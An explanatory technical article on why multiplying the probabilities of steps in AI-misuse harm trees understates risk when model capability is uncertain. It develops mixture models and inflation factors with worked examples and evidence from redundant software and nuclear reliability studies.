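# How much multiplying the probabilities of AI harm steps understates risk when capability is uncertain

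## What is multiplied in an AI harm tree, and what does that assume?

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for estimating the probability of accidents too rare to count. The analyst breaks the accident into smaller events, estimates the probability of each, and combines the probabilities according to the logic of the diagram. Fault trees came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of tree were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear power plants. AI risk analysts have since borrowed the approach. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits nine AI-assisted attack scenarios into steps and estimates each step separately.

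Much of the arithmetic in an AI harm tree is multiplication. If a harm needs three steps and each has probability 0.1, the product is 0.001. Multiplying is safe when the steps are independent, but not when all three depend on the same AI model, whose capability is uncertain. Each 0.1 is then an average over strong and weak versions of the model, and the product of the averages can be far below the probability that all three steps succeed.

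### The parts of a tree

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into a company's network and extort money. A fault tree starts from the harm, which analysts call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Here the top event is "the company suffers a serious loss". For it to occur, the group must gain access to the network and deploy malicious code there, and the code must do its damage before the defenders react. An AND gate joins these three events because all of them are necessary. The group can gain access either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in a system that faces the internet. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them. The events at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events, or steps.

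A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave too few to cause it. The extortion tree has two minimal cut sets, one with the deceived employee and one with the exploited flaw. Both also contain the deployment of the code and the damage.

The standard calculation is short. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, multiply the probabilities of the basic events in each minimal cut set, then add up the cut sets to approximate the probability of the top event. With 0.1 on each of the four basic events, each cut set comes to 0.001 and the top event to about 0.002. (If the four events really are independent, the exact figure is 0.0019, so the adding does little harm. The multiplying is the part to worry about.)

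An event tree runs the other way, starting from an initiating event, such as the group's first attempt on the company, and branching into success or failure at each later point. The probability of a complete route is again a product, this time of the probabilities on its branches. The rest of this section follows a single route, or equivalently a single cut set, in which the group deceives an employee, deploys the code and does the damage.

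### Three probabilities for the same step

An expert who has to give "the probability that the group deploys the code" could reasonably offer any of three numbers.

One is the marginal step probability, m, which is the expert's overall probability for the step before knowing how the earlier steps went. It averages over everything the expert is uncertain about, including the model's capability.

Another is the sequential step probability, which is the probability of a step given that every earlier step succeeded. In the case of deploying the code, it is the probability given that the group has already talked its way past an employee with the model's help.

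The last is the conditional step probability, p(θ), where θ is the model's capability. The expert assumes a definite capability level and gives the probability of success at that level, so p(θ) is a curve with one value for each θ. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, collect numbers close to this. They ask experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can solve, and to estimate the probability of a step when attackers have that model. They aim for about five such levels per step.

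These numbers obey different rules when multiplied. Sequential probabilities always multiply exactly. This is the chain rule of probability, which for three steps S₁, S₂ and S₃ reads:

P(S₁, S₂, S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂)

The vertical bar means "given", and a comma between steps means that both occur. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the steps are related. An analyst who has the correct probability of each step given the earlier ones can multiply them without further adjustment.

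At a fixed capability level θ, the probability of all three steps is exactly p₁(θ) × p₂(θ) × p₃(θ), provided the steps are conditionally independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the probability of the others once θ is fixed. This condition can fail. Murray and colleagues give the attacker's skill as an example of a common cause that can affect several steps at once, and skill varies between groups that use the same model. If skill varies a lot, success at one step is evidence of a skilled group even when θ is known. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by estimating each step's probability given both θ and success at the earlier steps, since the chain rule also holds at a fixed θ.

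Marginal probabilities are the least certain to give a correct product. Except by coincidence, their product is correct only if the steps are independent overall, with no shared uncertainty connecting them. Stamatelatos and colleagues restrict the multiplication rule to independent events and tell analysts to define each input to an AND gate "given" all the preceding ones wherever a dependency affects the system's logic. Their simple product for a cut set is therefore correct if the events are independent or if each probability is already conditional on the preceding events.

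Steps in a harm tree can be dependent for the analyst even when one does not influence the other. The handbook explains independence as one event having no influence on another, and its example of dependence is an overheating resistor that may change the chance that a nearby transistor fails. An analyst may find very little physical influence of this sort in the extortion tree, since deceiving an employee does not improve the malicious code. The steps are still dependent because successful deception is evidence that the model is good at this kind of work, and such a model probably writes better code.

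### The mixture model

The way to combine the steps correctly is to hold capability fixed, multiply, and only then average. Let f(θ) be the analyst's probability distribution over capability. Under conditional independence, the probability that all n steps succeed is:

P(all steps succeed) = ∫ p₁(θ) × p₂(θ) × … × pₙ(θ) × f(θ) dθ

This is a mixture model, a weighted average of the joint outcome over the possible values of θ. Each marginal is also an average, mᵢ = ∫ pᵢ(θ) f(θ) dθ. So an analyst who multiplies the marginals does the same two operations in the opposite order, averaging each step and then multiplying.

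The order makes no difference if the analyst knows θ, because there is nothing to average, or if only one step depends on θ, because the other probabilities are constants and come outside the integral. When θ is uncertain and two or more steps depend on it, the two results generally differ. The next section derives the size of the difference.

Credit analysts have used this model for years, because many borrowers can default at once when the economy worsens. In *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2023) apply a version of it to credit card holders. Given a set of common factors, each borrower defaults independently of the others. If all borrowers share the same conditional default probability Q, the marginal probability of default is the mean of Q, and the probability that k particular borrowers all default is the mean of Qᵏ. If we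 replace borrowers with attack steps and Q with p(θ), the probability that all k steps succeed is the mean of p(θ)ᵏ, whereas multiplying their marginal probabilities gives the kth power of the mean of p(θ).

### A two-state example

The simplest useful case has two levels of capability. The model is capable with probability 0.1, in which case each of the three steps succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each step succeeds with probability 1/90. The steps are independent at each level of capability.

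The marginal probability of each step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0111 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of three steps gives 0.001.

The mixture model gives 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.0111³. The first term is 0.0729 and the second is about one in a million, so the true probability is 0.073. The product of the marginals is too low by a factor of 73.

An analyst who assigned 0.1 to each step would be calibrated on each step taken alone. The product would also be correct if the group used a new model for every step, each drawn separately with a 10% chance of being capable. But real attackers are more likely to use the same model throughout, and if that model is capable, all three steps become likely.

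The distribution of outcomes changes along with the top figure. The expected number of successful steps is 0.3 in both calculations. If the steps were independent, the probability that none succeeds would be 0.729 and the probability that exactly one succeeds would be 0.243. In the mixture, these probabilities are 0.870 and 0.032. Partial success becomes rare because a weak model usually fails at every step and a strong one usually completes them all.

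### The gap as learning

The chain rule also gives 0.073, and working through it shows where the missing probability comes from. The first step has probability 0.1, as before. A capable model accounts for 0.09 of that and an incapable one for 0.01, so if the step succeeds, the probability that the model is capable rises from 0.1 to 0.9 by Bayes' theorem. The second step then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0111, or about 0.81. After a second success, the model is almost certainly capable.

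| Stage | Probability that the model is capable | Probability that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one success | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| After two successes | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.10 × 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.073, which matches the mixture. The first step is unlikely, but each later step is likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. An analyst who enters 0.1 for all three steps counts the same doubt about the model's capability three times.

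The analyst does this updating hypothetically and in advance, without observing an attack, by working out how likely the second step would be in the cases where the first has worked. If the first step fails, the probability that the model is capable drops to 0.011 and the second step's probability drops to 0.021. Averaged over both outcomes of the first step, the second step still has its marginal probability of 0.1, but the route to the top event includes only the cases where the first step succeeded.

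In theory, then, an analyst could ignore capability and ask experts for sequential probabilities, but people seem to find those hard to give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained of this in a 2016 post about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination after listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance at each. By the time Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had judged the late stages as they looked from 2015, without assuming that Trump had already won the early ones. He added that even people who know to make that assumption tend to update less on a success they imagine than on one they see.

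This is thin evidence for a general habit, because it is one election and Yudkowsky chose it after the surprise. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman seems right that splitting an outcome into stages is not in itself a mistake, since the chain rule is exact. The concern about updating too little is harder to dismiss. In the two-state example, an analyst who understood the rule but raised the second step only to 0.3 and the third only to 0.5 would arrive at 0.015, about a fifth of the true probability.

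## Why does uncertainty about capability raise the chance that every step succeeds?

Dividing the mixture probability of a route by the product of its marginals gives the inflation factor, R, which measures how many times too low the product is:

R = E[p₁(θ) × p₂(θ) × … × pₙ(θ)] / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

E[ ] means the average over the analyst's uncertainty about θ. If R is 1, multiplying the marginals introduces no error. In the two-state example, R was 73. The formulas below still assume conditional independence.

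### The formula for R

With two steps, the gap between the calculations is a familiar statistic. The covariance of p₁ and p₂ is E[p₁p₂] − m₁m₂. It is positive if the capability levels that make one step likelier than its average tend to do the same for the other. Dividing by m₁m₂ and rearranging gives:

R = 1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) / (m₁ × m₂)

If both steps have the same curve p(θ), with mean m, the covariance becomes the variance of p:

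R = 1 + Var(p) / m²

The last term is the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. R therefore depends on how uncertain p is relative to its mean. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.1, the mean is 0.6, and R is only 1.03. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the standard deviation is still 0.1, but the mean is 0.1 and R is 2.

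For two steps with different curves, R is 1 plus the correlation between p₁ and p₂ times the product of their coefficients of variation. A modest correlation can therefore raise R substantially if both steps are very uncertain. With a correlation of 0.3 and both coefficients of variation equal to 3, R is 3.7.

For n identical steps the formula is:

R = E[pⁿ] / E[p]ⁿ

The mean and variance of p determine R when n is two, but not when n is larger. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different values of R for five steps, because the average of p⁵ depends mostly on the highest values of p.

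### Why R is at least 1 when every step gets easier

That the error has a definite direction follows from an inequality that Chebyshev published in 1882. It is often called his association inequality to distinguish it from his better-known one about distances from the mean. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Chebyshev inequality* gives a one-line proof, which is easy to follow in terms of capability.

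Draw two capability levels, θ and θ′, independently from the analyst's distribution. If p₁ and p₂ both rise with capability, the higher level is at least as good for both steps. The two differences below therefore never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative:

[p₁(θ) − p₁(θ′)] × [p₂(θ) − p₂(θ′)] ≥ 0

Expanding this product gives four terms. Two take both steps at the same capability level, and each averages E[p₁p₂]. The other two mix levels and are subtracted, and each averages m₁m₂ because the draws are independent. The average is therefore 2E[p₁p₂] − 2m₁m₂ ≥ 0, so the true probability that both steps succeed, E[p₁p₂], is at least the product of the marginals, m₁m₂.

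The inequality extends to a third step because p₁ × p₂ also rises with capability, so it can be treated as a single curve and paired with p₃. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps. The argument requires the curves to rise with capability but assumes nothing else about their shape or about the distribution over θ, so the direction of the error is much easier to establish than its size. For two steps, R equals 1 only if one of the curves is flat over the capability levels the analyst considers possible.

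Capability can be more than one number, since a model might be good at coding and poor at persuasion. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* covers this case. It calls two quantities associated if any two functions of them have a covariance of at least zero, as long as neither function decreases when either quantity rises. Independent quantities are associated, as *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (2020) mentions. So even if coding skill and persuasive skill were independent, R would still be at least 1, provided that more of either skill never made a step harder. It would be exactly 1 if each step used a different skill. The guarantee can fail if the skills trade off and models that are better at coding tend to be worse at persuasion.

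It also fails if one step becomes harder as capability rises, as might happen with a safeguard that itself uses the model. Take two equally likely capability levels. The first step has probability 0.1 at the low level and 0.9 at the high one, and the second has the reverse. Both marginals are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.09 at either level. R is 0.36, and multiplying overstates the risk. With three or more steps of which only one falls, the proof breaks down because the combined curve of the others and the falling step need not go in either direction. R can then end up on either side of 1. (If every curve falls, the inequality holds as before.)

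The same inequality shows that adding an identical step to a route never lowers R. Applied to pⁿ and p, it gives E[pⁿ⁺¹] ≥ E[pⁿ] × m. Dividing both sides by mⁿ⁺¹ leaves R for n + 1 steps on the left and R for n steps on the right. The same holds if the extra step has a different curve, as long as that curve rises.

When the steps are identical, R is at least R₂ⁿ⁻¹ for n steps, where R₂ is its value for two steps. Each extra step multiplies R by the probability of that step given the earlier successes, divided by its marginal probability. This multiplier never shrinks as steps are added, because every success is further evidence that the model is capable (the formal proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). In the two-state example, R₂ is 8.1, so R is at least 66 for three steps, and its actual value is 73. If the coefficient of variation is 1, R₂ is 2 and R is at least 16 for five steps.

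### The ceiling

R can't grow without limit, because all the steps cannot succeed more often than the least likely one does. The true probability is at most the smallest marginal. When the smallest marginal is divided by the product of all of them, it cancels, leaving:

R ≤ 1 / (product of all the marginals except the smallest)

An analyst can calculate this from the marginal probability of each step alone, without a model of capability. The table assumes that every step has the same marginal probability.

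| Marginal probability of each step | Largest possible R, two steps | Largest possible R, five steps | Steps needed before R can reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 3 |

If the experts consider every step likely, the error is small however uncertain they are about capability. The error can reach orders of magnitude only if several steps are fairly unlikely. One very unlikely step is not enough, because the chance that every step succeeds cannot exceed that step's own probability. For example, if three steps have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.01, the product is 0.0073 and the true probability that all four succeed is at most 0.01, so R is at most 1.4.

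R reaches the ceiling if each step is certain to fail below some capability level and certain to succeed above it. All the steps then succeed whenever capability exceeds the highest of these levels, which is exactly when the least likely step succeeds. For real steps, the chance of success presumably rises more gradually with capability. In the two-state example, where even a capable model failed at each step one time in ten, R was 73 and the ceiling was 100.

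If no step gets harder as capability rises, the probability that every step succeeds lies between the product of the steps' individual probabilities and the smallest of them. For three steps with a probability of 0.1 each, the range is 0.001 to 0.1. This range is wide, but the product is at its lower end, so it is the most optimistic figure consistent with the estimates.

### The same mathematics in redundant software

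Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs can make one very reliable system. In a 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens if some inputs are harder than others for every team.

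In Eckhardt and Lee's model, q(x) is the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random fail independently on any particular input, so both fail with probability q(x)². Over inputs drawn at random, both fail with probability E[q²], which exceeds E[q]² by the variance of q. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures across random inputs are independent only if q is the same for essentially every input. The same formula gives the probability that two identical attack steps both succeed, with capability levels in place of inputs and successful steps in place of failing programs.

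Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that both have a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The difference is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together relative to their average. Eckhardt and Lee also warned against taking a low rate of shared failure as a sign of independence, since the departure from independence depends on how much the probability q varies between conditions.

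Eckhardt and Lee's numerical example shows how much that matters when failures are rare. They had no data on q, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. On about 99% of inputs, no program fails. On the remaining 1%, between 1% and 10% of programs fail, and harder inputs are rarer. An average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting a majority-vote system's failure probability below one in a billion requires five versions under the independence formula and seventeen under their model.

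For this distribution, the formula for identical steps gives an R of about 145 for two programs failing together and about 29,000 for three. R is this large because nearly all the failures fall on 1% of the inputs, even though no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the dependence through learning, much as with the attack steps, because one program's failure suggests that the input is difficult. In the paper's worked example, a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.0000336 under independence, so R is 110. Once one program has failed, the other has about a 64% chance of failing.

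### Testing independence

These distributions were assumed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment that tested whether real programs behave this way. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

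Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The tenfold figure is an average over very different pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. R for this pair is about 1,070, the maximum possible given how often each program failed. Another Irvine program failed 260 times but shared no failures with any Virginia program.

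Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small problem and might not extend to other programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed correlated failures and suggested that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause them.

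Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts 115. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

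Redundancy still helped even though the failures were dependent. Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Similarly, a harm that needs five steps can still be much less likely than a harm that needs one, even when R is large, but assuming the steps are independent overstates the difference.

In the software experiments, difficulty varies from one input to the next, so a million runs show how often failures coincide. But a particular AI model has one capability level, shared by every attack that uses it. R describes the analyst's uncertainty about that level, which counting attacks with a single model would not measure. The software results are good evidence that a hidden common factor can produce large errors, but they don't measure how uncertain analysts are about AI capability.

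### When difficulties differ

Under Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions the error can only go one way, because all the programs come from the same population and a variance is never negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty curve, and the probability that both programs fail is:

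E[q_A × q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

If the inputs that are hard with method A are easy with method B, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would, so R is below 1. The same is true of a route in which one step gets easier as capability rises and another gets harder.

Measurements sometimes show negative covariance. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. In the second program, 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed another.

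| | Average missed by code reading | Average missed by testing | Product | Estimated share missed by both | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 41.2% | 47.2% | 19.4% | 19.9% | 1.03 |
| Second program | 44.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% | 0.82 |

Both programs were checked with the same two methods, and only the faults differed. Someone who had seen only the second result might have concluded that combining reading with testing always works better than independence would predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini likewise saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for software versions in a real application without measuring it.

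### AI systems that check each other

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) applies the two-curve version of the model to AI systems that write and check software. In the paper, b(x) is the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) is the probability that the checker misses it. The probability that a flaw gets through is E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). If b and t both rise with some common difficulty, the covariance is at least zero by Chebyshev's inequality.

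Ghanem argues that shared training data and shared model families strengthen this effect, because models tend to miss the same flaws they tend to write. Using a different company's model may not help much if both companies trained on the same public code. Ghanem proposes measuring a "coincident-failure ratio", which is the same as R for two steps. It equals the checker's miss rate on flaws the builder wrote divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere.

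Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 2% of tasks end up with an undetected flaw. If the checker misses 60% of the builder's own flaws, the true rate is 6%, three times the estimate.

Ghanem hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers from one model family fail together, but the paper reports no new experiment. The nearest evidence concerns programs that do the same job. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the reliability gained by majority voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. According to Ghanem, the study covered twelve models and 224 problems, and voting among five programs from different models delivered less than half of the expected gain.

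## Which distributions of step probability push the error past a factor of ten?

For two identical steps, R reaches 10 only when the standard deviation of p is three times its mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. With more steps, R reaches 10 with a much narrower distribution, and how much narrower depends on the shape.

If the steps are identical, R is E[pⁿ] / E[p]ⁿ, so capability affects R only through the distribution of p. It is therefore easiest to work with that distribution directly, without asking which capability levels produce it.

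### State-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers met this problem when estimating how often equipment fails. A single pump fails too rarely to have much of a record, so analysts pool the records of similar pumps and estimate one failure rate for all of them. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the others. The industry calls this dependence state-of-knowledge correlation. It comes from what the analyst doesn't know, so even pumps with no physical connection can have it. In common-cause failure, by contrast, one event, such as a flood, disables several pumps at once.

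The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the effect in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty and credits the description to *Pitfalls in risk calculations*, a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. The NRC uses data from that paper to analyze a system of two valves that fails only if neither opens. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, and squaring it gives 2.25 in a million. But the mean of the squared probability is 6 in a million, so R is 2.7.

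The same data include the average of the fourth power, which gives an error factor, R, of about 316 for four such valves. For two valves, the same uncertainty gives an error factor of less than three.

*Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) measures the effect with the same ratio as R. It compares the lognormal and the gamma, the two distributions that nuclear analysts most often use for equipment that runs continuously. At least as relevant for AI harm steps are a distribution with only two possible values and the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 as a probability must.

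### Two possible values

Suppose p is h with probability q and 0 otherwise. The model either has some chance at each step or is useless for all of them. The mean of p is qh and the mean of pⁿ is qhⁿ, so:

R = qhⁿ / (qh)ⁿ = q^(1−n)

Because h cancels, R depends on the probability q that the model is capable but not on how well a capable model would do. If q is 0.1, R is 10 for two steps, 100 for three and 10,000 for five.

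With five steps, R reaches 10 even when q is 0.56. Suppose an analyst with no extreme opinions thinks it slightly more likely than not that the model can help at all, and would give each step a probability of 0.5 if it can. Each step's marginal probability is then 0.28, and multiplying the five marginals gives about 0.0018. The correct probability is 0.56 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.018.

In the earlier two-state example, where q was also 0.1, R for three steps was 73 instead of 100 because even the weak model had a small chance of succeeding at each step.

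### The beta distribution

Few analysts would say that p has only two possible values. The beta distribution spreads it over the whole range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a record of past trials with a successes and b failures. The mean is a/(a + b), and after i successes in a row the probability of the next success is (a + i)/(a + b + i). The chain rule then gives the probability that all n steps succeed:

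E[pⁿ] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Dividing by the nth power of the mean gives R. The sum a + b measures how firm the analyst's opinion is. When the sum is small, a single success can change that opinion a lot, as it would if the opinion were based on a short record.

The sum also fixes the correlation between the outcomes of any two steps, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. That correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). (It is a correlation between outcomes. The probabilities behind the outcomes are the same p for every step, so they are perfectly correlated.)

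With a mean of 0.1 and a + b = 10, half of the distribution lies below 0.074 and only 5% lies above 0.28, which seems a moderate amount of doubt. The doubt is much greater with the same mean and a + b = 1, where half of the distribution lies below about 0.001 and 8% lies above 0.5.

| Steps | R if a + b = 10 (correlation 0.09) | R if a + b = 1 (correlation 0.5) | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
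| 2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | about 2,450 | 10,000 |

Multiplying the five marginals gives 0.00001 in both cases, but the true probability is 0.0005 with the firmer opinion and 0.024 with the looser one.

Many people would ignore a correlation of 0.09, and for two steps that would understate the risk by less than a factor of two. With a + b = 10, the probabilities of five steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened, are 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36. Each increase is modest, but the product is 50 times what it would be if every step stayed at 0.10. At this mean, a correlation of only 0.04 makes R equal to 10 for five steps.

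### The gamma distribution

Nuclear analysts often describe a failure rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter α and a scale. The scale cancels out of R, leaving:

R = (1 + 1/α) × (1 + 2/α) × … × (1 + (n − 1)/α)

The coefficient of variation is 1/√α, so a small α means a wide distribution relative to its mean.

Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, calculates the effect with failure data from US nuclear plants. For a motor-driven pump that has to run for 24 hours, α is 0.5. Multiplying the mean failure probabilities of two pumps gives 1.9 in 100 million, but the correct figure is 5.8 in 100 million. For three pumps, multiplying gives 2.7 in a trillion, but the correct figure is about 40 in a trillion. R is 3 for two pumps and 15 for three, as the formula predicts. For an emergency diesel generator, α is 2, and R for two generators is about 1.5.

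### The lognormal distribution

If p is lognormal, its logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A lognormal suits an analyst who thinks in multiples, for example that an estimate could be off by a factor of five either way.

Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, uses a convenient property of this shape, which is that any power of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal. The logarithm of pⁿ has mean nμ and variance n²σ², so the mean of pⁿ is exp(nμ + n²σ²/2). The nth power of the mean of p is exp(nμ + nσ²/2). Dividing the first by the second gives:

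R = exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2)

Song and Kim's 2023 conference paper has a misprint in this derivation. It gives the mean of pⁿ as exp(μ + σ²/2), which is the mean of p itself. Taken literally, that would put R at its ceiling for every σ. The formula for R that follows in the paper is correct.

A set of n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two steps make one pair, three steps make three pairs and five steps make ten. For the lognormal, R is therefore its two-step value raised to the number of pairs.

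Engineers usually state the width of a lognormal as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals exp(1.645σ).

| Error factor | R, two steps | R, three steps | R, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 87 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 | about 14,000 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 | about 320 million |

Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, check one of these entries by simulation. They take two events that share a lognormal probability with mean 0.10 and error factor 5, and calculate the probability that both occur. Multiplying the means gives 0.01, while both their formula and 20,000 simulated samples give 0.026. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a manual from the US electricity industry's research institute, finds that this underestimate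 grows with the error factor and is larger for three correlated events than for two.

The bottom right entry is suspect because the formula for R omits the mean of p, which limits how large R can be.

### Same mean and variance, different answers

Beyond two steps, a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to correct the product. For three steps R also depends on skewness, which measures how much further a distribution stretches above its mean than below it. If c is the coefficient of variation and γ is the skewness, then:

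R = 1 + 3c² + γc³

This follows from writing the average of p³ in terms of the mean, variance and skewness of p, then dividing by the cube of the mean.

Giving all four shapes the same mean and variance shows how much the last term matters. With a mean of 0.01 and the variance of a lognormal with error factor 10, each shape has a coefficient of variation of 2.5, and R for two steps is 7.1.

| Shape | Skewness | R, three steps | Probability of the third step after two successes |
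|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point (0 or h) | 2.1 | 50 | 0.07 |
| Beta | 4.6 | 89 | 0.12 |
| Gamma | 4.9 | 94 | 0.13 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 357 | 0.50 |

The terms that depend only on the mean and variance, 1 + 3c², contribute about 19 to each R. Skewness supplies the rest.

The last column may be the most useful for choosing between the shapes. All four analysts start at 0.01 and move to 0.07 after one success. After a second success, the two-point analyst stays at 0.07, because the first success had already ruled out the possibility that the model is useless. The lognormal analyst goes up to 0.50. The lognormal is the wrong choice for an expert who finds that jump absurd, even if its mean and variance match the expert's opinion.

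The shapes keep this order for any number of steps. After i successes, one more step multiplies R by 1 + c² for the two-point shape, by 1 + ic² for the gamma and by (1 + c²)ⁱ for the lognormal. The multiplier for the beta lies between those for the two-point shape and the gamma. The lognormal multiplier is never smaller than the gamma one, because (1 + x)ⁱ is at least 1 + ix when x is positive and i is a whole number of at least 1 (Bernoulli's inequality). Song and Kim report a proof that, for equal means and variances, the lognormal effect is never below the gamma effect. *Comparison of state-of-knowledge correlation effect* (Song and Kim, 2024), the journal version of their work, adds the beta to the comparison.

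An analyst might believe in a distribution other than these four. Among all distributions with this mean and variance, the two-point shape gives the smallest R. The largest R comes from putting as much weight as possible on p = 1. That distribution has roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance that every step is certain to succeed, and otherwise gives each step a probability of 0.0094. R for three steps is then about 620. So even if the mean and variance are known exactly, R can vary by a factor of twelve.

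The distribution with the largest R describes a view someone could actually hold, that AI will probably add almost nothing to an attack but has a small chance of making the whole attack easy. A person with this view and the two-point analyst would report the same mean and standard deviation for each step.

### Where the lognormal breaks down

The lognormal figure of 357 is wrong for a probability because a lognormal quantity has no upper limit. In this example only about one part in 30,000 of the distribution lies above 1, but cubing gives the largest values so much weight that values of p above 1 supply 58% of the average of p³. Dropping them lowers R to about 149, and counting them as exactly 1 lowers it to about 180. Both figures are still well above the 94 from the gamma, so the lognormal's long upper tail does raise R, but by less than the formula gives.

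Adding steps makes the problem obvious. After three successes, the formula gives a probability of 3.6 for a fourth. For five steps it gives an R of about 320 million, but the maximum for steps with a probability of 0.01 is 100 million. An R of 320 million would mean that all five steps succeed together 3% of the time, although each succeeds only 1% of the time.

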